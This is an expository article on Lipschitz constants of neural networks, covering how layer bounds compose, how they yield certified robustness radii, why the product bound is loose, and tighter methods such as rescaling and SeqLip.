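# How Lipschitz bounds and certified robustness compose across network layers and chains of models

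## Lipschitz constants, certificates and the rule for composing them

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 10, moving the input by 0.01 from any starting point and in any direction moves the output by at most 0.1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the inequality behind this definition to Rudolf Lipschitz's 1864 study of Fourier series.

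Machine learning researchers took up the Lipschitz constant because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a trained network misclassify them. Testing a network against known attacks gives evidence only about those attacks, whereas a bound on the constant lets researchers prove that no alteration within a certain distance of a particular input will change the network's answer. They call this proven distance a certificate.

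A neural network is a chain of layers, and many AI systems are chains of networks, each working on the output of the one before. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers or networks gives a bound for the whole chain, so someone who knows only the parts can still prove something about the whole. But the product is usually too large, often by a wide margin, and much of the research on the subject tries to reduce it.

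### The definition, and why the norm matters

Let $f$ map a space $X$ with distance $d_X$ to a space $Y$ with distance $d_Y$. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$d_Y(f(x), f(x')) \le L\, d_X(x, x') \quad \text{for all } x, x' \in X.$$

A Lipschitz bound is any number proven to be at least as large as that smallest $L$. Papers often use one term for both. For example, *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) calls every number that satisfies the inequality a Lipschitz constant, and adds that the smallest one is usually the one of interest but cannot always be found.

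The definition does not specify the two distances, so a Lipschitz constant means little unless both are stated. Three norms are commonly used to measure changes in lists of numbers such as pixel values. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The $\ell_2$ norm, or ordinary Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change. Brightening every pixel of a 28 by 28 image by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$, 2.8 in $\ell_2$ and 78.4 in $\ell_1$.

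The choice of norm can reverse a comparison between two methods. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) trained a network on small images and obtained a median certified radius of 1.02 in Euclidean distance. If every pixel may change at once, that radius covers a change of only 0.036 per pixel. Kolter and Wong, using the same architecture but aiming at the $\ell_\infty$ norm, had reported protection up to 0.1 per pixel for more than 94% of examples. The Euclidean method therefore gives the weaker guarantee when an attacker may change every pixel slightly, but Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that it does much better when the attack is measured in Euclidean distance.

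The input and output distances may also differ from each other. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines a constant from the $\ell_p$ norm to the $\ell_q$ norm for this case, and describes the definition as non-standard in mathematics but useful for certification. In a chain, if the distance on one stage's output differs from the distance on the next stage's input, the product of the constants must include a conversion factor. Going from $\ell_\infty$ to $\ell_2$ on $n$ numbers can multiply the bound by up to $\sqrt{n}$.

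### The constants of single layers

A fully connected layer computes $Wx + b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a fixed vector. The difference between two outputs is $W(x - x')$, since $b$ cancels. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest value of $\|Wa\| / \|a\|$ over all nonzero vectors $a$, which is called the operator norm of $W$. For the Euclidean norm, this is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of $W$. The matrix maps a ball of radius 1 to an ellipsoid, and the spectral norm is the length of the ellipsoid's longest half-axis. For the $\ell_1$ norm, the operator norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any column, and for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it is the largest such sum in any row.

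The matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has column sums 7 and 5, row sums 3 and 9, and singular values $\sqrt{45}$ and $\sqrt{5}$. Its constant is thus 7 in $\ell_1$, 9 in $\ell_\infty$ and about 6.7 in $\ell_2$. Only inputs that differ along the direction $(1,1)$ actually suffer the full Euclidean stretch of 6.7.

Convolutional layers, the standard building block of image networks, are also linear, so the same rule applies to the very large matrix that carries out the convolution. Batch normalisation is linear once training is over. It multiplies each of the network's internal values by a fixed factor, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest of those factors in absolute value.

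Activation functions sit between the linear layers. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The distance between two numbers either stays the same or shrinks under ReLU, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 in each of the three norms. Luo and colleagues give constants of 1 for the hyperbolic tangent, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. They also show that the exact Euclidean constant for softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, is 1/2, not 1 as earlier papers had assumed. Using 1 made bounds looser than necessary but didn't invalidate any proof, whereas using a value below 1/2 could have.

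### Composing the parts

Suppose $g$ has Lipschitz bound $L_2$, $f$ has Lipschitz bound $L_1$, and $f$ takes the output of $g$ as its input. Applying the definition to $f$ and then to $g$ gives

$$\|f(g(x)) - f(g(x'))\| \le L_1 \|g(x) - g(x')\|$$

$$\le L_1 L_2 \|x - x'\|.$$

Repeating this argument along a network of $K$ layers shows that the product of the $K$ layer bounds is a bound for the whole network, called the product bound. For linear layers with ReLU between them, each ReLU contributes a factor of 1, so the product bound is the product of the linear layers' spectral norms.

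Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced both this idea and adversarial examples to deep learning in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They treated a network as a cascade of operators, bounded each layer by its norm and multiplied the bounds. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit them with the first upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small product rules out adversarial examples below a certain size, but a large product does not imply that adversarial examples exist, because the true constant may be much smaller.

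Gouk and colleagues also stress that the product of the layers' constants may be larger than the smallest constant of the chain, even when each layer's constant is exact. Two layers reach the full product only if the earlier layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the later layer stretches most.

Networks also branch and rejoin, and three more rules cover those cases. If two functions receive the same input and the network adds their outputs, the triangle inequality bounds the constant of the sum by $L_1 + L_2$. If the network instead places the two outputs side by side in one longer vector, the squared output distances add, and in Euclidean distance the bound is

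$$\sqrt{L_1^2 + L_2^2}.$$

A residual block, the unit of most very deep networks, adds its input to the output of a few layers, giving $x + \phi(x)$. The identity map has Lipschitz constant 1, so if $\phi$ has Lipschitz bound $L$, the block has bound $1 + L$.

The 1 added by each skip connection makes a large difference in deep networks. Ten plain layers with a bound of 0.5 each have a combined bound of about 0.001, but if each layer is inside its own residual block, the combined bound is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

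Luo and colleagues combine these rules into one formula for any feedforward network whose branches meet by addition. The formula multiplies the constants of the modules along each path from input to output, then adds the products for all paths. Two residual blocks in a row have four paths, with total $1 + L_1 + L_2 + L_1 L_2 = (1+L_1)(1+L_2)$. They recommend cutting a network wherever all paths run through a single module, bounding the pieces separately and multiplying the bounds, and they describe the result as significantly tighter. But as the example suggests, the two totals are equal if each piece is bounded by its own sum over paths. Cutting helps when another method gives a better bound for a piece.

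### From a bound to a certified radius

A classifier scores each class and outputs the one with the highest score. This output jumps at the boundary between two classes, so, as Brau and colleagues note, no classifier with more than one possible output is Lipschitz in the strict sense. The Lipschitz bound $L$ applies to the vector of scores, $F(x)$.

The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second-highest:

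$$M(x) = F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x),$$

where $y$ is the winning class. Now let someone add a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, and write $\Delta$ for the resulting change in the score vector. In Euclidean distance $\|\Delta\|_2 \le L\|\delta\|_2$. For any rival class $j$, the lead of $y$ over $j$ changes by $\Delta_y - \Delta_j$. The most damaging use of a change of fixed length is to split it evenly, lowering the winner and raising the rival by $\|\Delta\|_2/\sqrt{2}$ each, which costs the winner $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$ of its lead. The remaining lead over every rival is therefore at least

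$$M(x) - \sqrt{2}\, L\, \|\delta\|_2,$$

and it stays positive as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\, L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Brau and colleagues give the general form, in which inputs and scores are both measured in the $\ell_p$ norm and the factor $\sqrt{2}$ becomes $2^{1/q}$, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For $\ell_\infty$ the factor is 2, because every score may then shift by the full amount.

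With a margin of 1.4 and $L = 10$, the certified radius is $1.4 / 14.14$, or about 0.099. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of this size can move one pixel by about 25 of the usual 255 brightness steps, or every pixel of a 28 by 28 image by a little less than one step. If the true constant is still 10 but the best available proof gives an upper bound of only 100, the certified radius shrinks to about 0.0099, even though the network is just as robust.

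A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness without a bound on the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying all scores by 1000 multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by 1000, so the certified radius doesn't change. Brau and colleagues give an example using an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. An ordinary 56-layer residual network had a margin of 10.2 on this image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

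The derivation also gives a looser bound than necessary because it treats the score vector as a whole. Tsuzuku and colleagues give a sharper variant for networks that end in a linear layer. Let $L_{\text{sub}}$ be a Lipschitz bound for everything before that layer, and let $w_i$ be the layer's row of weights for class $i$. The lead of $y$ over $j$ then has Lipschitz bound $L_{\text{sub}}\|w_y - w_j\|_2$, and the certified radius is the smallest value, over all rivals $j$, of the current lead divided by this bound. This radius is never smaller than the one from the $\sqrt{2}$ formula when $L$ includes the last layer's spectral norm as a factor, and it is larger when two classes have similar weights.

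### Which numbers can certify

The term "Lipschitz constant" is used for three different quantities: a network's true constant, a proven upper bound on it, and an estimate from sampling. Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the true constant exactly is NP-hard, even for two-layer networks. Dividing by a proven upper bound, such as the product bound, can make the radius smaller than necessary, but the radius is still valid. Sampling many inputs and recording the steepest slope gives only a lower bound, because the network may be steeper at an input that wasn't sampled. Dividing by a lower bound can give a radius that is too large, so the estimate certifies nothing, however many samples are used.

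A certifier, the procedure that computes the radii, is sound if it never declares an input robust when a perturbation within the stated radius changes the answer. In practice, numerical error in the spectral norm can break soundness. The usual way to compute the norm is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose until the direction of largest stretch dominates. Brau and colleagues warn that this method approaches the norm from below, so stopping early underestimates $L$ and inflates every radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues add an error term that makes the estimate an upper bound with a probability of at least about 20% per random start. Running 128 starts and keeping the largest result brings the chance of failure below one in $10^{12}$. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so stopping it early does not underestimate $L$.

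A similar mistake is possible with convolutions. Some early work rearranged the convolution kernel into a matrix and used that matrix's spectral norm as the layer's norm. Gouk and colleagues found that the two can be very different, and Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that the matrix's norm never exceeds the layer's.

A certificate can also be wrong because of a bug in the software that computes it. Tobler and colleagues formally verified a certifier for Lipschitz-bounded networks and, in the process, found exploitable faults in the reference code of GloRo, an earlier and well-known method. Brau and colleagues report one of their demonstrations, in which a model had certificates at radius 1.58 for 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but adversarial examples within that radius turned up at an even higher rate. This happened because the program divided by the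 wrong number, not because the theorem was wrong.

### Global and local constants

A global Lipschitz constant holds for every pair of inputs, while a local one holds for pairs within a stated region, commonly a ball around one input, and can be far smaller. The function $x^2$ has no finite constant on the whole number line, because it keeps getting steeper, but between $-1$ and $1$ its constant is 2. Standard self-attention, the mechanism by which language models weigh the parts of a text against each other, also has no finite global constant. Luo and colleagues review proofs of this, along with explicit bounds for inputs of limited size.

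A global Lipschitz bound $L$ has to be computed only once, and each certificate then takes a single run of the network to read off the margin. A local bound needs a new calculation for each input and holds only within its region. If that region is a ball of radius 0.5 and the formula gives 0.8, the certified radius is 0.5.

Tsuzuku and colleagues set out how the quantities line up for one correctly classified input:

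$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L_{\text{bound}}} \le \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L_{\text{global}}} \le \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L_{\text{local}}} \le \text{smallest adversarial perturbation},$$

where the last step assumes a region large enough to contain that perturbation. Some slack can remain at every step. Even an exact local constant may certify less than the true distance to the nearest change of answer, since it assumes that the steepest slope in the region continues all the way to the boundary.

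### Robust, certifiable and correct

A network is robust at an input if no perturbation up to a given size changes its answer. It is certifiable if someone can establish this by computation. Brau and colleagues insist that neither property implies the other. Training on attacked images may leave a network very hard to fool while offering no means of proving it. A linear classifier, on the other hand, comes with an exact formula for the distance to its boundary, and that distance may be tiny. A failed certification is for the same reason no evidence of an attack: the bound may simply be too loose. (Certificates that rest on added random noise hold only with a stated probability.)

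A certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign and the certificate is sound, the network will make the same mistake on every image within the certified radius. In the extreme case, a network that gives the same output for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and an infinite certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues observe that their training method would produce such a network if the user demanded an extremely large radius.

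Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which it also has a certified radius of at least a stated size. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 620 of those have a certified radius of 0.5 or more, as do 40 of the images it misclassifies. Its ordinary accuracy is 90% and its certified robust accuracy at 0.5 is 62%. The 40 misclassified images are excluded even though their predictions are certified as stable. The true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust at that radius may be higher than 62%, since some correct predictions are robust without a proof.

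The measure needs labelled test data, which a system in use doesn't have. The certifier can still give a radius for a new input, but the radius doesn't show whether the answer within it is correct.

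## Why the product of layer bounds is loose

The product bound equals a network's true Lipschitz constant only if some input change is stretched as much as possible at every layer. In most networks no such change exists, so the product is too large. The certified radius, which is the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$ times the bound, is then too small by the same factor. Four causes account for much of the excess, and each can appear in a network with only one or two units per layer.

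### Misaligned directions

Take two linear layers, $W_1$ followed by $W_2$:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$W_1$ doubles any change in the first coordinate and cuts any change in the second to a tenth, and $W_2$ does the opposite. Both have a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4. But together the layers double each coordinate's change once and cut it to a tenth once, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.2. Adding a ReLU between the layers changes neither the bound nor the true constant.

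Ten such pairs in a row have a product bound of $4^{10}$, about $10^6$, but a true Lipschitz constant of $0.2^{10}$, about $10^{-7}$. With a margin of 1, the product bound certifies a radius of about $7 \times 10^{-7}$, while the true constant would certify about 7 million.

If a network had no activation functions, anyone could multiply its matrices together and take the spectral norm of the result. Activation functions rule this out, because the input decides which units are on. Virmaux and Scaman, in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, worked out how much alignment a layer of activation functions can restore. They assumed that each linear layer stretches one direction far more than all the others. Let $u$ be the direction in which the earlier layer sends out its most stretched change, and $v$ the direction that the next layer stretches most, both as vectors of length 1. With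 nothing in between, the two layers reach only a fraction

$$\Big|\sum_i u_i v_i\Big|$$

of their product bound. In a wide layer, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so this fraction is close to zero. ReLU can raise it. By switching off the units at which $u_i v_i$ is negative, it stops the negative terms from cancelling the positive ones.

For independent random directions, the best choice of units to switch off gives a fraction that approaches $1/\pi$, about 0.32, as the layer gets wider. Each activation layer then makes the product bound too large by a factor of at least $\pi$. A network with five linear layers has four activation layers, so its bound is too large by a factor of at least $\pi^4$, or about 97. Virmaux and Scaman present this as an idealised case. In a trained network, the directions of neighbouring layers are not independent, and a layer's second-largest singular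 value may be close to its largest. This looseness disappears if a layer stretches all directions equally, because it then has no preferred direction to misalign.

### Units that never activate

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give a chain of two units:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y).$$

Each unit has a Lipschitz constant of 1000, so the product bound is $10^6$. But $y$ is never negative, so $-1000y$ is never positive. This makes $z$ zero for every $x$, so the true constant is 0.

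Researchers call a unit like the second one dead. Training without regularisation doesn't repair it, because a unit that never activates has zero gradient and its weights don't change. Those weights still contribute to the layer's spectral norm.

Whether a unit is dead can depend on which values the earlier layers are able to produce. A second example from the same paper, with numbers filled in, is

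$$z = 10^6\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - 2)\big).$$

When $y$ is below 2, $z$ is one million. Between 2 and 3, $z$ falls to zero with a slope of a million, and above 3 it stays at zero. If the earlier layers can output values between 2 and 3, the last two layers can amplify a change in $y$ by the full factor of $10^6$. If the earlier layers only output values below 2, $z$ never changes. We can't tell which case applies from the last two layers alone.

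### Biases

The product bound uses only the weights and the steepest slope of each activation function. It ignores the biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds. Consider

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + b_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + b_2).$$

The first layer has weights $(1, 1)$ and the second has weights $(1, -1)$. Both weight vectors have length $\sqrt{2}$, so the product bound is 2 whatever the biases are. If $b_1 = b_2$, the two terms cancel everywhere and the true constant is 0. If $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = -1$, the function rises with slope 1 between $-1$ and $1$ and is flat elsewhere, so the true constant is 1. The biases determine where each unit is steep, and so whether the units add up or cancel.

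Kuang and colleagues first consider pieces of a network that contain only one linear layer, such as a linear layer followed by a bias and an activation function. They prove that the product bound is exact for these pieces, for almost every choice of square weight matrix and biases. To do so, they choose an input that puts every unit at its steepest slope at once. Near that input, the piece multiplies small changes by the weight matrix and the steepest slope, so it reaches the full bound.

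This no longer holds with a second linear layer. In their ReLU construction, $d$ hidden units receive the same input number, and the output layer adds them with weights that alternate between $-1$ and $1$. Each weight matrix has a spectral norm of $\sqrt{d}$, so the product bound is $d$. If the biases are equal, the units cancel in pairs and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between $1$ and $-1$, every pair has the same nonzero slope for inputs between $-1$ and $1$, and the true constant is $d/2$. With 100 hidden units, the product bound is 100 in both cases, while the true constant is 0 or 50. A similar construction with the hyperbolic tangent and 100 units has a true constant of 0 for one choice of biases and at least 29 for another. With sine as the activation function, the true constant can be anything from 0 to the product bound, depending on the biases.

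The theorems show that such networks exist, but don't show that training tends to produce them. They still limit every method that ignores biases, because a bound that uses only the weights has to be valid for all biases. For the ReLU construction with 100 units, such a bound can never be below 50, even when the true constant is 0.

### Badly scaled weights

For any positive number $\alpha$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. One can therefore multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 1000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1000, and the network will compute exactly the same function. The spectral norms may change, though. Suppose that a layer of two ReLU units has the identity matrix on either side, so that the product bound is 1. Rescaling the first unit in this way turns the matrices into

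$$\begin{pmatrix} 1000 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.001 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with spectral norms 1000 and 1. The product bound is now 1000, and the true constant is still 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version whose product bound is as large as one likes. The harm comes from unequal scales within a layer. If every unit in the layer has the same factor, it cancels in the product.

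Good scales can lower the bound in the same way. In the pair of layers with entries 2 and 0.1, dividing the first hidden unit's incoming weight by 20 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 20 makes the first layer multiply everything by 0.1 and the second multiply everything by 2. The product bound falls from 4 to 0.2, the exact Lipschitz constant. In the example with two biases, however, no choice of scales brings the product bound below 2.

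Layers can also cancel each other without any activation functions. If one layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, every input is left unchanged. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product bound is 100. For any chain of square matrices that leaves every input unchanged, Kuang and colleagues prove that the product bound equals 1, the true constant, exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally.

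### How the slack compounds

Slack multiplies across layers. If the product bound were loose by a factor of 1.5 per layer, this would hardly matter in a network of two or three layers, but over 50 layers the bound would be loose by a factor of $1.5^{50}$, or about $6 \times 10^8$.

Kuang and colleagues write that earlier papers found the product bound to be loose by factors from $10^2$ to more than $10^{20}$, but their citations support this range only weakly. For the factor of $10^2$, they cite a figure in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018). That figure shows straight lines enclosing a sigmoid curve and does not compare Lipschitz bounds. Zhang and colleagues do say that bounds from the norms of weight matrices can be very loose.

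The upper figure, $10^{20}$, comes from a plot in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019). The plot shows bounds for a 100-layer network with random, untrained weights. An excess factor of only about 1.6 per layer multiplies to about $10^{20}$ over 100 layers, so the figure is believable, but it isn't evidence about trained networks.

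### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Measuring the slack exactly requires the true Lipschitz constant, which Virmaux and Scaman showed is NP-hard to compute. Roughly, this means that a fast method for computing it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one despite decades of trying.

A two-layer ReLU network computes $M_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(M_1 x)$. At a given input, each hidden unit is either on and passes its value through unchanged, or off and outputs zero. A diagonal matrix $D$ records this pattern, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Near that input, the network acts like the matrix $M_2 D M_1$. The network's true Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of $M_2 D M_1$ over all patterns that some input can produce. With 20 hidden units there are up to about a million patterns, and with 100 up to about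 $10^{30}$.

The proof shows that no shortcut through these patterns can work for every network, unless fast methods exist for all those other problems too. It starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard: given vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, choose numbers $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$ between 0 and 1 so as to make

$$\sum_i (h_i \cdot \sigma)^2$$

as large as possible. The best choice always includes one made up only of zeros and ones. Now build a network in which the vectors $h_i$ are the columns of $M_1$ and $M_2$ is a single row of ones. If $\sigma$ is the diagonal of $D$, then $M_2 D M_1$ is the row of numbers $h_1 \cdot \sigma, \dots, h_n \cdot \sigma$, and its squared length is exactly the sum above. As long as the vectors are linearly independent, some input produces each pattern. Anyone who could compute the network's Lipschitz constant quickly could therefore solve the original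 problem quickly.

This is a worst-case statement, so it doesn't rule out good approximations, or exact answers for small networks or networks with very few inputs.

### Gaps measured on trained networks

For larger networks, researchers can bracket the true constant between the steepest slope found at any sampled input and the product bound. Virmaux and Scaman did this for two families of trained ReLU networks. The first had only two input dimensions and 20 units per layer, so a search over a fine grid came very close to the true constant. The second consisted of convolutional networks for MNIST digits, which have far too many input dimensions for a grid, so Virmaux and Scaman searched for steep points with simulated annealing, a randomised search method.

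| Linear layers | Product bound, two inputs | Steepest slope found | Ratio | Product bound, MNIST | Steepest slope found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 | 174 | 25.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 | 790 | 22.2 | 36 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.51 | 45 | 12,141 | 43.6 | 278 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 | 4.5 million | 107.8 | 42,000 |

In the networks with two inputs, the steepest slope rose less than threefold between 4 and 10 layers, while the product bound rose almost 600-fold. If the gap between them is spread evenly over the activation layers, each layer loosens the bound by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2. That is less than the factor of $\pi$ in the idealised case, but still enough to make a certificate for a deep network useless.

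The ratios for the MNIST networks are probably too high. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, simulated annealing found a slope of only 5.77 where the grid found 17.1, and it may have missed steep points in the MNIST networks too. Even if the steepest slope in the ten-layer MNIST network were 10 times what annealing found, the product bound would still be about 4,000 times too large.

Virmaux and Scaman also computed the product bound for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and got $3.62 \times 10^7$. With a margin of 10, this bound certifies a radius of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, whereas changing a single pixel by one of its 255 brightness steps changes the input by about 0.004. They thought the bound was probably well above the true constant, and an approximate calculation with their refined algorithm, SeqLip, gave a value about six times lower. But they gave no lower bound for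 AlexNet, so their results don't show how much of the $3.62 \times 10^7$ is slack.

Shallow networks can have much smaller gaps. For a three-layer MNIST classifier, Kuang and colleagues computed a product bound of 26.78, while a tighter method gave 17.88. Because 17.88 is also an upper bound, the product is at least about 1.5 times the network's true Lipschitz constant.

Fazlyab and colleagues offer some evidence on which cause matters most. For MNIST networks with five hidden layers, their proven upper bounds were close to the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they call a naive lower bound. They concluded that the true Lipschitz constants were also close to this norm. If so, most of the slack in the product bound for these networks comes from layers whose strongest directions don't line up or whose scales cancel, because multiplying the matrices together before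 taking the norm removes exactly that slack.

But for ReLU networks, this norm isn't always a lower bound. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of its two weight matrices is 2. The product treats both units as active at once, and no input activates both. Dead units or biases could therefore make the true constants of the MNIST networks lower than Fazlyab and colleagues concluded.

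The widest gap on a trained network comes from Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found that its product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope at any of 200,000 images. The bound was already around $10^{27}$ before training, which they attribute to its exponential growth with depth.

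Training had a less consistent effect on the gap. In a fully connected network with 256 units per hidden layer, the sampled slope grew 63-fold during training and the product bound 66-fold, so the ratio of the bound to the slope hardly changed. With 65,536 units per layer, the sampled slope grew 40-fold and the product bound only 10-fold, so the ratio fell to about a quarter of its initial value.

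Sampling could have missed the steepest places and made the lower bound too low, so Khromov and Singh checked for this in several ways. For a smaller residual network, ResNet18, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the steepest slopes and blended them into a million new inputs. The slopes at these blends were higher than at ordinary images, but by less than a factor of 2. On a different dataset, images altered by an attacker also raised the estimate only marginally.

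They also trained a small classifier on points in a 10 by 10 square, which they could sample densely. The steepest slope among a million points spread over the square was 144.2. The steepest slope at a training point was 135.8, within 6% of that value, while the product bound was 389.1, or 2.7 times as high. In this example the function was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some of the training points lay close to those boundaries.

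These checks make it likely that ResNet50's slopes near real photographs are much closer to the sampled value than to the product bound. They don't prove that its global constant is small. A million points cover a 10 by 10 square at a spacing of about 0.01, but no feasible sample covers an input space with 150,528 dimensions, and a network could have a narrow steep region far from any photograph. Khromov and Singh make their claim about the region around the data. That region also matters for most certificates, because an attacker starts from a real input and changes it only slightly. Some of the gap may not come from multiplying layer bounds, since even an exact global constant could be much larger than the slopes near the inputs that a certificate is meant to protect.

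## Tighter bounds from analysing several layers together

Researchers have tightened the product bound by analysing neighbouring layers together instead of one at a time. They aim for a better upper bound rather than the exact Lipschitz constant, which is hard to compute. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that computing it is NP-hard even for ReLU networks that take a single number as input. The hard cases have more than one hidden layer. With only one, we can find the constant by listing the inputs at which each unit switches on or off and checking the slope in every interval between them.

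A small function is enough to compare most of the methods:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x).$$

Both units are off when $x < 0$, where $f$ is flat, and on when $x > 0$, where $f(x) = x$, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The incoming weights $(3, 2)$ have length $\sqrt{13}$ and the outgoing weights $(1, -1)$ have length $\sqrt{2}$, so the product bound is $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.10.

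### Choosing better scales

The cheapest improvement keeps the product bound but first rescales the hidden units. Multiplying unit $i$'s incoming weight by $d_i$ and dividing its outgoing weight by $d_i$ leaves $f$ unchanged, while the product bound becomes

$$\sqrt{9d_1^2 + 4d_2^2}\;\sqrt{1/d_1^2 + 1/d_2^2}.$$

This is smallest when $d_1^2$ and $d_2^2$ are in the ratio 2 to 3, where it equals 5. No choice of scales gives a smaller bound, because spectral norms don't depend on the minus sign in $f$. The norms are the same at every scale for $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, whose true constant is 5.

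In a larger network each hidden unit has its own scale, and a standard optimiser can search for good values. Every choice of scales gives a valid bound, so the bound holds wherever the optimiser stops.

Kuang and colleagues show that rescaling also works for activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, even though the rescaled network then computes a different function. Near any input, the original network acts like the product of its weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix of activation slopes between each neighbouring pair. Diagonal matrices commute, so one can place a diagonal matrix of scales on one side of each slope matrix and its inverse on the other without changing the product. One can then merge these into the neighbouring weight matrices and take the norms of the rescaled matrices.

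### SeqLip

Virmaux and Scaman's SeqLip accounts for how the linear layers on either side of an activation layer align. For a network with one hidden layer, it computes the spectral norm of $M_2 D M_1$ for every on/off pattern $D$ and keeps the largest, whether or not any input produces that pattern. For $f$, the four patterns give slopes 0, 3, $-2$ and 1, so SeqLip gives 3. The slope of 3 comes from the pattern with the first unit on and the second off, which no input to $f$ produces.

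For deeper networks, SeqLip splits each inner matrix in two using the singular value decomposition, which expresses the matrix as a rotation, a stretch along fixed axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). It takes the square root of the stretch and assigns one copy to the activation layer before the matrix and one to the activation layer after it. It then solves a separate problem for each activation layer and multiplies the answers.

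SeqLip gives a much tighter bound than the product bound for the chain of ten misaligned pairs from the previous section. Its bound is about $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with a product bound of about $10^6$ and a true constant of about $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$.

But a layer of 100 units has $2^{100}$ patterns, so for wide layers Virmaux and Scaman replaced the full search with an approximate one. This search can miss the worst pattern and return a number below the true maximum. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, warn that such estimates are not strict upper bounds, although they are often upper bounds in practice. The sixfold improvement for AlexNet came from such an estimate, so it can't support a certificate.

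### The slope restriction as an inequality

A method that is both fast and sound needs to cover all the patterns without listing them. The slope restriction makes this possible. Compare the network at two inputs, and let $\Delta v$ be the difference in what one hidden unit receives and $\Delta z$ the difference in what it puts out. The slope of ReLU stays between 0 and 1, so $\Delta z$ lies between 0 and $\Delta v$. A single quadratic inequality expresses this:

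$$\Delta z\,(\Delta v - \Delta z) \ge 0.$$

If $\Delta v = 6$, an output change of 4 gives 8, which satisfies the inequality. An output change of 7 gives $-7$, and so does a change of $-1$, so the inequality rules out both. For slopes between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the general form is

$$(\Delta z - \alpha\,\Delta v)(\Delta z - \beta\,\Delta v) \le 0,$$

which also covers activation functions such as GELU, whose slope runs from about $-0.13$ to 1.13. It doesn't cover functions that compare units with one another. MaxMin, for instance, sorts the units in pairs and needs inequalities of its own.

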